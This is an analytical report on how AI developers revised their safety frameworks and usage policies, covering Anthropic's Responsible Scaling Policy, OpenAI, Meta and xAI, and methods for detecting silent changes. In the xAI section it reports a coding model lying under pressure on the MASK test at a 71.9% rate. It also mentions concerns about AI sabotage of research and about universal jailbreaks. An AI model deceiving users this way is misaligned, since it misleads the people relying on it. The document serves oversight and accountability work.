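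Research on privacy policies suggests that language models can be good at this kind of work. In *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a person and a model described the same statements from company policies, and where they differed, a second person chose the better description without knowing which was the model's. The second person significantly preferred the model's descriptions in four categories and the human's in none. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared models with the human labels in OPP-115, a widely used collection of privacy policies. The best configuration was about as useful as another human annotator, although it did slightly worse than people on what data companies collect directly from users.

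Models are less accurate on cases where people disagree. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) used language models to classify 3,726 passages from the same collection. Accuracy was 81.3% where all three human annotators had agreed, but 57.7% where they had not. According to the paper, agreement between models reflects clear instructions and an easy task more than shared expert judgement. That fits Zhu's experience, in which the models agreed on whether "will" had become "may" but disagreed about whether a vague changelog line gave readers enough information.

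A sensible approach would be to have models match commitments between versions and flag the material changes, and have people decide what the developer's account disclosed. Zhu has released the sample of fifty commitments with its instructions, so two people with no stake in the result could do the missing human check without repeating the whole study.

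## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: small edits, a rewrite and a second document

Anthropic is the only developer that has published redlines of its safety framework, and it keeps all nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) online. This makes its revisions easier to check than any other developer's, but critics have accused the company more than once of quietly weakening the policy.

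Until 2026, Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set stricter safeguards for more capable models. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and ASL-3 to the next level of risk. The table lists each version with a summary of how Anthropic described the revision.

| Version | Effective date | Redline | Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | None | Initial version |
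| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | None | Eleven itemised changes |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | None | "Minor updates" to capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | "A minor revision" to a footnote |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | None | "A comprehensive rewrite" |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Mostly clarifications |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | More powers for an oversight trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
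| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Five changes, including to the threshold for automated AI research |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page, on 2 December 2026.

### The promise to define the next level

In the first version, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The company would therefore have to decide what counted as the next level of danger before it had a commercial interest in the answer.

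On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The same day, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the current policy did not define ASL-4. According to the article, a company spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that the current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. The reporter replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was nearing a threshold, and that the policy no longer included them.

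The reporter also had to correct the article to acknowledge that a redline linked from Anthropic's version page discusses the change. A reader pointed out in the comments that the changelog of version 2.1 did too. Anthropic wrote there that it had "decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations", meaning evaluations for the level above the current one. It explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

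So Anthropic did disclose the change. But the note on its version page, which more people probably read, mentions the new promise and not the one it replaced. Even the spokesperson directed the reporter to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog records the decision under March 2025.

Comparing versions 2.0 and 2.1 should have revealed the deletion seven weeks before the launch. Comparing only the two latest versions in May, 2.1 and 2.2, would have missed it, because neither contained the promise. The redline mentioned in the reporter's correction was probably the one for version 2.2, since Anthropic's page has none for 2.1. If so, the explanation appeared there as unmarked old text in the changelog. Anyone checking a promise from 2023 has to compare each version since then with the next, or the first with the latest.

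Anthropic did not break the policy in force when it released the model. It also described the ASL-3 protections as precautionary, because it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 definitely needed them. Obsolete's larger complaint was that a commitment means little if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy "at any time", because the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This review may well prevent careless revisions, but it is internal. The current policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

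### A footnote about insiders

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also changed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard defines which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

Previously, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so an insider now has to meet only one of the two conditions to fall outside the standard. The edit changes only a few words and leaves every "will" and "may" in place, so a program that looked for weaker verbs would miss it.

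In its changelog, Anthropic gave reasons for the change. For biological and chemical weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model. For models that automate AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

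Critics disputed both arguments. A thief might want a valuable model for reasons other than building weapons, and the model could then spread to people who did want weapons. A less careful developer could use stolen weights to speed up its own research. Critics also questioned whether the exclusion was minor, since a "sophisticated insider" could be anyone with access to systems that process model weights, and nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had that access. Criminals often break into companies through an employee's account, so excluding many employees might also weaken protection against outsiders.

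The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the footnote. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it, and the company's security might have met the new standard but not the old one. There are innocent explanations too, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. A diff shows when the standard changed, but only evidence from inside the company could show whether Anthropic had been meeting the old one.

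Critics called this change quiet as well, although Anthropic had published the old and new wording, its reasons and a redline. One detailed criticism appeared on 23 May, nine days after the edit and a day after Anthropic activated the standard. Its author credited Anthropic with making its changes easy to see.

This looks similar to the inattention in finance, but it does not fit neatly with Cohen and colleagues' finding that changed wording predicted little about later returns when companies made explicit comparisons with the previous year. Anthropic made its comparison explicit, and the change still attracted little visible attention until a product launch made it matter. Perhaps hardly anyone opened the redline, or perhaps readers agreed that the change was minor. Researchers have no download log for the redline, as they do for SEC filings, so this one case cannot settle whether inattention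 was the cause.

An alert on 14 May would have given outsiders eight days to respond. Some people suggested a public comment period before changes take effect. Others defended late changes, arguing that risks become clearer as a decision approaches, so a careful company might reasonably conclude that a lower standard is enough. That is a fair point, but a company might also lower a standard late because it can't meet it, and outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. Anthropic explained why it thought the lower standard was sufficient, but not why it made the change that week.

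### The pause commitment and the rewrite

At the start of version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Further on, it dealt with the case in which a model still in training turned out to be as capable as one that required ASL-3 security:

> we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard

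Version 3.0 dropped this unconditional promise. Zhu identifies the following as its closest counterpart:

> We will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this

The second promise applies only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The current version also promises a delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither of these promises applies if a competitor has a similarly capable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

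Software would have trouble finding this change. The two quoted passages have twelve words each and share only "we will", so their word overlap is 2 × 2 / (12 + 12), or 0.17. The sentence-matching method that Tao and colleagues used for privacy policies would most likely treat them as an unrelated deletion and addition. Diff programs also line up two documents by their stretches of unchanged text, and a rewrite leaves few of these. Of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced from version 2.2, only nine were kept without a material change.

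The next revision, version 3.1, was much easier to follow. It kept 56 of the previous version's 60 commitments unchanged, and its redline had only 15 marked passages, six of them editorial. Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0. A redline would have marked almost the whole document, so a table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been more useful.

Anthropic now promises to record the differences from the previous version in the policy's changelog. The changelog entry for the rewrite has two sentences and a link to Anthropic's announcement, and together they omit many of the smaller losses. For example, the old policy committed Anthropic to keeping a list of other capabilities that might need safeguards stronger than ASL-2, and neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions that this commitment was removed.

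The old policy also required a comprehensive assessment when a model had used four times as much "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic announced a new schedule for risk reports but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger. Readers would have to infer even some of the changes that Zhu counts as announced. For example, Zhu includes the removal of a promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances, because Anthropic had said that it was replacing its hard unilateral commitments in general.

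### Why Anthropic gave up the unilateral pause

Anthropic presented the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If only the careful ones pause, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports.

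Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. He said the old policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the capabilities in question. If a test result would force a company to stop while its competitors continued, everyone involved would have a strong reason to interpret the result favourably. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But a rule that heavily penalises honest measurement can be worse for safety than a weaker rule that leaves people free to report what they find.

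This argument is stronger when the tests are hard to interpret, as they had become. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Karnofsky's supporters can say this is exactly the situation he described. Critics can reply that Anthropic withdrew its promise just as keeping it was about to become a burden, and the two accounts may both be true.

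In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the release, Karnofsky also argued that many readers had misunderstood the earlier versions. People had come to see the policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", but the company had always been able to revise it. The text had also always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair point about the text, and a reason for anyone tracking commitments to record the escape clauses too. It is less reassuring to someone who had relied on the promise, because a restriction that the company can withdraw under competitive pressure offers little protection when it is most needed.

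Outside reactions were mixed. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance institute, concluded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. They welcomed the new risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

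A weaker promise does not always lead to weaker conduct. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's measures as voluntary. The February rewrite had removed Anthropic's obligation to pause under conditions it had set in advance, so outsiders now have less basis for objecting if it decides not to.

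### One definition, several commitments

The revisions since February have been smaller, and Anthropic has explained them better. For instance, version 3.4 reduced the group entitled to see completely unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic stated both the old and new rules in its changelog and said it made the change because some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

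Edits to definitions are harder to assess. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since the rewrite, in versions 3.1 and 3.4. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, for reasons that probably include the automation of research. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold in this way if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating.

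The change also affects commitments elsewhere in the policy, which defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses this threshold. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it is in the lead applies only to highly capable models, as does its promise to get an external review of heavily redacted risk reports. A later threshold therefore postpones both obligations. A diff would show the text of both promises as unchanged, so a monitor also needs to record which commitments depend on each definition.

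Anthropic's descriptions of version 3.1 also differ slightly. On its web page, the company wrote that neither of the two main updates significantly changed the substance of the policy. In the changelog, it described the changes as mostly clarifications but said the update to the research threshold involved "some substantive changes". Someone who read only the web page would have had less reason to open the redline.

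### The Frontier Compliance Framework

On 19 December 2025, shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The company says it wants to keep the RSP focused on the most important measures instead of expanding it to cover every legal requirement. Gallagher describes the legally binding framework as much thinner and vaguer than the voluntary RSP, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

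Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise legal obligations. That may be right, but any company that could be fined for breaking its own policy has a reason to promise less in the legally enforceable document. Without a separate document, Anthropic might have weakened the RSP instead.

The new framework is also harder to check. Its changelog describes all four versions, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts it. On 2 March 2026, six days after the RSP rewrite, version 1.1 revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models", according to the changelog. Without the original text, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered the tiers. The framework has legal force, but it lacks the complete public history that the voluntary RSP has. Anyone who had saved the earlier files could supply the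 missing text.

Having two documents also makes deletions harder to interpret. In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic said it expected its security audits to include a sample-based check of whether its controls worked, and independent testing by "expert red-teamers who are industry-renowned". Version 3.0 left out both. The July 2026 version of the compliance framework states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic's account of the rewrite did not connect this statement to the deleted passage.

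A monitor that tracked only the RSP would report that Anthropic had dropped its security audits. Zhu first labelled the commitment as removed too, and changed the label to "relocated" only after three more runs of the language model had all found the passage in the compliance framework. "Relocated" is more accurate, but it understates the change, because the compliance framework omits the sampling and the renowned testers.

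Tracking both documents would not fully solve the problem either. The compliance framework already existed when Anthropic rewrote the RSP, so the sentence about independent review might have been there since December. In that case, a diff in February would have shown a deletion from one document and no matching addition to the other. Only the July text survives, so it is also possible that Anthropic had no public commitment on the subject for several months. To spot moved passages, a program would have to search every current document for a match to each deleted passage, which it could do only if someone had saved all the documents on the right dates.

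The two documents can also become inconsistent. Anthropic revised the research threshold in the RSP on 8 July 2026 but did not update the compliance framework to match until 24 July. For those sixteen days, the voluntary policy and the legally binding one apparently had different thresholds for the same danger.

A commitment can also move within a document. The RSP now has a table with one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for its recommendations for the whole industry. In the second column, Anthropic writes that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its models will not cause specified harms. A program searching for the topic would still find it, but a reader can tell only from the column heading that Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow the recommendation.

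A monitor has a growing number of documents to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the RSP, and the roadmap has a separate record of updates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is planning another policy framework, on the speed of AI development. Each document may be reasonable in itself, but a monitor has to treat them as a set.

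### Does scrutiny discourage specific promises?

Some people who track AI companies' commitments worry that publicising broken or weakened promises may do harm. Only specific promises can be shown to have weakened, so a developer that promises nothing, or only to act "as appropriate", will rarely appear on a list of retreats. Other companies may conclude that vagueness is safer. Such a list can also mislead readers, because a developer that makes ten serious commitments and drops three may still be doing more than one that made none.

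Anthropic's critics could write about the insider footnote because the company had defined which insiders it meant and published a redline of the change. Some of those critics thought most other developers' policies were worse, and Obsolete acknowledged that Anthropic appeared to be keeping most of its commitments. xAI has no silent revision rate because it published no account of any of its revisions, so a reader who looked only at the rates might think that Anthropic had the bigger problem.

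One suggested remedy is a table with a row for each desirable practice and a column for each company. Each cell would show whether the company had never promised the practice, had promised it or was doing it, so a promise would count as an improvement on silence. Stelling and colleagues similarly score every framework against the same criteria. A developer that weakens a strong policy would lose points but could still rank above one whose policy had always been weak. However, companies' commitments are often too vague, or too different from one another, to fit into such a table.

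Critics could also judge developers most harshly when they weaken a commitment without disclosing it. A developer could then drop a bad commitment without much criticism if it said plainly what it had dropped and why. Under this approach, Anthropic would get credit for its changelog entry on ASL-4 and face criticism for its incomplete account of version 3.0. This would work only if critics treated publishing no account at all as the worst result.

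Anthropic's roadmap offers a possible model. The company says it will try not to lower the roadmap's non-binding goals merely because it can't meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives former goals with their original wording, target date and outcome. One was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks and have it match or outperform everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027, recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. A goal that Anthropic had missed or lowered would be a better test of the system, because successes are easy to record.

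Nobody has measured whether scrutiny makes developers' policies vaguer. After the criticism in May 2025, Anthropic kept publishing redlines for its smaller revisions, but it also replaced its specific lists of future safeguards with a more general requirement to argue that its models are safe. Anthropic said it made that change because the lists were too rigid, and there is no evidence that fear of criticism was the reason.

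Even if scrutiny has some deterrent effect, ignoring weakened promises would make specific promises less credible. Customers and regulators can rely on a specific promise more than a vague one partly because abandoning it would embarrass the developer, which is less likely if nobody notices. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish each developer's starting point and disclosures alongside any promises it has weakened or dropped, but a poor reason to stop comparing versions. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction about the company as a whole in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, arguing that a developer can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

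## OpenAI, Meta and xAI frameworks: omitted changes and replaced files

OpenAI, Meta and xAI did not publish redlines of their safety frameworks as Anthropic did, so outsiders had to find changes by other means. OpenAI left some changes out of a changelog, Meta replaced a file without giving it a new version number, and xAI published new versions without saying what had changed.

### OpenAI's twelve-item changelog

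On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the December 2023 Beta version of its framework with version 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a changelog of twelve numbered items, and the company published an announcement the same day.

OpenAI also reported bad news in the changelog. It said that it would no longer handle persuasion (the risk that a model helps someone manipulate people on a large scale) under the framework and that it was giving safety drills a lower priority.

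OpenAI also disclosed that it may adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first confirm the release, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. In the changelog, OpenAI described this as an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards", which gives little indication that the safeguards could become weaker. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), states more plainly that "we may adjust our requirements". Zhu counts the change as announced because of the changelog, but the announcement is a better reason to do so.

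OpenAI omitted at least two other changes from both accounts. In the Beta version, it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. The nearest equivalent in version 2 begins "If we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" and commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators only "when available and feasible". OpenAI now decides whether a model needs outside testing, and the new promise does not mention governments.

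The second omission is a footnote about models derived from existing ones. Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely to reduce running costs). If the original model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, such versions "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. This is sensible for a quantised copy, which should be no more capable than the original, but less reassuring for a model fine-tuned on laboratory biology, because OpenAI might have to test the model to learn that it had become more capable.

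Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed a closely related change within about a day. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported on 16 April that Adler had criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models and written that it was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Adler pointed to a promise from December 2023 to test fine-tuned versions. Such tests can show how dangerous a model might become in the wrong hands. In version 2, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning a model for this purpose only as an example of what it might do "if the weights will be released". In the changelog, OpenAI says it was providing more detail on how it draws out a model's full capabilities. This entry would have led a reader to the right passage without indicating that the commitment had narrowed.

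Adler was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework. Most of the other people Goldman and Kahn quoted discussed persuasion or the clause about competitors, both of which OpenAI had announced. Only Adler raised a change the company had not spelled out, and nobody in the article mentioned the loss of outside access. One article is a small sample, but it fits the earlier evidence that people mostly notice the changes a company points out.

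The article includes no reply from OpenAI to Adler, and the company does not seem to have explained the omissions since. The closest thing to a defence is that it introduced the changelog with "Key changes include", so it never claimed the list was complete. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog."

### Two files called version 1.1

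Version 1.1 of Meta's framework is dated 3 February 2025. By 28 March, Meta had replaced the file with an altered one with the same version number and published no account of the edit. Zhu found the difference by comparing Internet Archive copies.

The most important edit changed which models the framework covers. According to an unofficial copy in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* originally applied to forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In the replacement, Meta deleted "match or" and an earlier use of "most advanced". The framework then applied only to models that exceeded the capabilities of existing ones.

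If a competitor released a model that could help people build a biological weapon, and Meta then developed an equally capable one, the original framework would have covered Meta's model. The new sentence, read literally, would exclude it. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether Meta reasoned that a model adds little danger if it can do only what existing models already do, or was just tidying a clumsy sentence.

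Meta also changed its rule on when to withhold a model. The rule had applied to models that significantly helped to bring about "a catastrophic outcome". After the edit, it applied to those that helped with "a threat scenario", Meta's term for a particular route to a catastrophic outcome. The edit might make the rule apply sooner, because helping with one step is enough, or less often, because Meta has to have identified the route in advance. Zhu classes both edits as material.

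Meta treats an outcome as a catastrophic risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not already bring it about without advanced AI. Another edit in the same file replaced "i.e." with "e.g." in the definition of this term, which turned a complete list of the relevant respects into a list of examples. Zhu classes this edit as immaterial, though a lawyer might consider it material.

Meta was much more open about the next revision. On 7 April 2026 it published version 2 under a new title, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The changelog, which Zhu quotes, clearly describes a weakened commitment: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'"

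The change may be smaller than this line suggests. In version 1.1, Meta said it would not release a model in the "high" risk category, but also that it would add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate, after which it could presumably have released the model. Version 2 makes this route explicit and requires "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also contains new promises, such as publishing a report on the risks of each major release and a document describing how its models should behave. Zhu therefore records the change to the release rule as going in both directions, although the codebook counts it as a weakening.

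A change that a developer discloses in a changelog can therefore attract more criticism than a more important change that it doesn't disclose. Meta's changelog is incomplete, and it could not have made up for Meta's earlier silence about the March edit, because Meta calls version 2 the "second iteration" of the framework and doesn't count that edit as a version. Anyone who compared version 2 with the March file would have started from the narrower scope without knowing that it had ever been broader.

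### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on 20 August 2025 to replace a draft from February, was unusual in setting a numerical condition for releasing a model:

> maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK

MASK is a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. The model answers each question twice, once in a neutral setting and once in a situation that rewards a false answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a customer asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Saying yes counts as a lie if the model answers no to the neutral version. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

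Six days after adopting the threshold, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports that a new coding model had exceeded it, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The model card does not mention the threshold. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the rate, because the training taught the model to answer any request that did not clearly express a prohibited purpose. It also wrote that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

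This justification has some merit. xAI ran the test without the software the model uses to carry out coding tasks, so a question about a zoo may reveal little about how the model behaves when it edits a program. But the threshold made no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same report that customers could use this model as a general-purpose chatbot. Gallagher argues that loss of control, the risk the threshold was meant to address, is if anything greater for models that act on their own. If xAI thought the test was unsuitable for such models, it could have said so in the framework a week earlier.

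The watchdog blog AI Lab Watch identified the breach within weeks in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and noted a week after posting that xAI had not replied. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) brought the story to a wider audience about a month after the release. It quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accusing xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". However, xAI's critics relied on a score that the company had published itself.

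AI Lab Watch also criticized the threshold itself, arguing that MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has almost nothing to do with whether it secretly pursues goals of its own. The limit was also more lenient than it sounds. Refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could pass with very few honest answers. Grok 2, an older model, answered only 14% of the questions honestly, even though its lie rate was 63%. The breach is good evidence that xAI did not treat its own condition as binding, though it does little to show that Grok Code Fast 1 was dangerous.

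xAI had three obvious options after the breach: apply the threshold, add an exception or drop it. For ten months it did none of these in the framework. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a renamed version dated 30 December, the sentence is the same word for word. xAI added a statement that the framework complied with California's law on safety frameworks, which was about to take effect. According to Gallagher, a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, apparently by mistake.)

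By April 2026 xAI had changed the test. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the questions as "a modified version of the MASK dataset". In August xAI had cited the published dataset and mentioned no modification. The change may have improved the test, but a limit of one in two is stricter or looser depending on how hard the questions are. Comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed the change, because the framework named the test but did not specify its questions.

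xAI removed the threshold on 30 June 2026. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) does not mention MASK. Instead, xAI says it will determine "whether each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". It also dropped its other numerical condition, that a model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The new text refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but does not specify them.

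xAI did not explain this revision or its earlier ones. Much of the new vocabulary comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which xAI cites, so the company may have rewritten the framework mainly to suit European rules. Some changes were improvements, as xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if the result is acceptable. Zhu counts 24 weakened commitments in this revision, 10 strengthened ones and 10 new ones.

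Losing a threshold that even its critics considered nearly meaningless may not matter much for safety, but it matters more for oversight. In August 2025 anyone could compare 71.9% with "less than 1 out of 2" and see that xAI had broken its rule. If xAI released the same model under the June 2026 wording, it could judge the risk acceptable, and an outsider would have no number to show otherwise.

### What a file hash detects

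Meta labeled its framework version 1.1 both before and after the March edit, so the only reliable way to tell the files apart was by their contents. Zhu recorded a hash for each file, a 64-character code computed from its contents, which makes the comparison easy. The hash begins 9fa301d for Meta's original file and 8f88ef3 for its replacement. A program that downloaded the file every day and compared hashes would have flagged the change on the first day they differed.

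Dates on documents are no more reliable than version numbers. On 21 or 22 August 2025, according to AI Lab Watch, xAI edited the report on its Grok 4 model but did not change the line "Last updated: August 20". The original said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had tested Grok 4's hacking abilities. The edited report still claimed outside testing but no longer named the tester. At about the same time, xAI replaced its framework with a copy that no longer listed the institute among the organisations that had helped it decide which biological topics to block. Zhu classes the edit to the framework as immaterial because it changes no commitment. But a reader who sees both deletions, rather than just one, may wonder whether the institute had objected to how xAI described its role. Nobody has publicly explained the deletions.

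Most of the replacements were minor. Zhu's main text describes two of the nine as material, but the appendix lists 16 differences and marks only two as material, both in Meta's file. OpenAI corrected dashes and commas in June 2025, Google DeepMind fixed the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Microsoft repaired garbled words. A hash shows only that two files differ, so someone has to run a diff to tell corrections like these from a change of scope.

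A diff works best when a developer quietly replaces a file, because nearly all the text stays the same and a reader can check the few changes in minutes. It helps much less after a rewrite like OpenAI's, which kept only nine of the Beta framework's 41 commitments without a material change.

Hashes work better for PDF files than for web pages. On web pages, they would raise false alarms like the one ConductAtlas raised about Meta's framework on 8 July 2026, when the only change was new headlines. A program that watches only the page that links to a PDF can miss that the file has been replaced if the link stays the same.

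The table shows which checks would have revealed each change, assuming that someone had saved the earlier version.

| Change | File hash | Diff | Reading the changelog against the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI weakens its promise of outside access | No help, as the new version was public | Yes, among many other edits | Yes |
| OpenAI adds a footnote on derived models | No help, as the new version was public | Yes, among many other edits | Yes |
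| Meta narrows the framework's scope | Yes | Yes | No changelog |
| xAI releases a model above its limit | No | No | No |
| xAI modifies the MASK test | No | No | No |
| xAI drops the MASK threshold | No | Yes | No changelog |

For OpenAI, the most useful check was to trace what happened to each old commitment and see whether the changelog recorded it. This takes longer than running a diff, but someone who already knows the old commitments can do part of it within a day, as Adler did.

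The two cases in which every check fails have a different cause. xAI changed what it did but not the text of its framework. AI Lab Watch found the breach by comparing the current framework with a current report on a model, rather than two versions of the same document.

A hash check would have missed even the removal of the threshold because xAI published the new version as a separate file, as Google DeepMind did with version 3.1. Once someone had found that file, a program that looked for deleted numbers would have flagged "1 out of 2".

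## Usage policies and public pledges: whether deleted words foretold conduct

In finance, small changes in wording predicted later trouble, but only on average across thousands of companies. There seems to be no comparable study of whether AI developers delete commitments before they change their conduct. The evidence so far is a few well-known cases. OpenAI dropped a ban on military uses, Google dropped a pledge on weapons and surveillance, and OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Critics read each deletion as a sign of what the company would do next. Two other changes, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, seem to have caused false alarms.

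### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and kept weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Decoder published screenshots of both versions.

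The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI had said only that it was making the document "clearer" and "more readable", so this was a silent change. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, wrote that the change had mostly gone unnoticed until The Intercept's report. At least one volunteer did examine the revision. In a memo for Open Terms Archive, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai (2024) described the new universal rules as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples, which gave no indication that a ban had been removed.

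OpenAI's explanation became more specific as reporters asked more questions. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and declined to say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission". In a statement quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI said it was "already working with DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. OpenAI said it had not been clear whether the old ban allowed this.

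Some of the conduct came before the edit and was already public, because DARPA had named OpenAI as a collaborator in August 2023. Other military work came later. In December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril, which makes military drones and other weapons, announced a partnership on defences against drones. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for military and administrative use.

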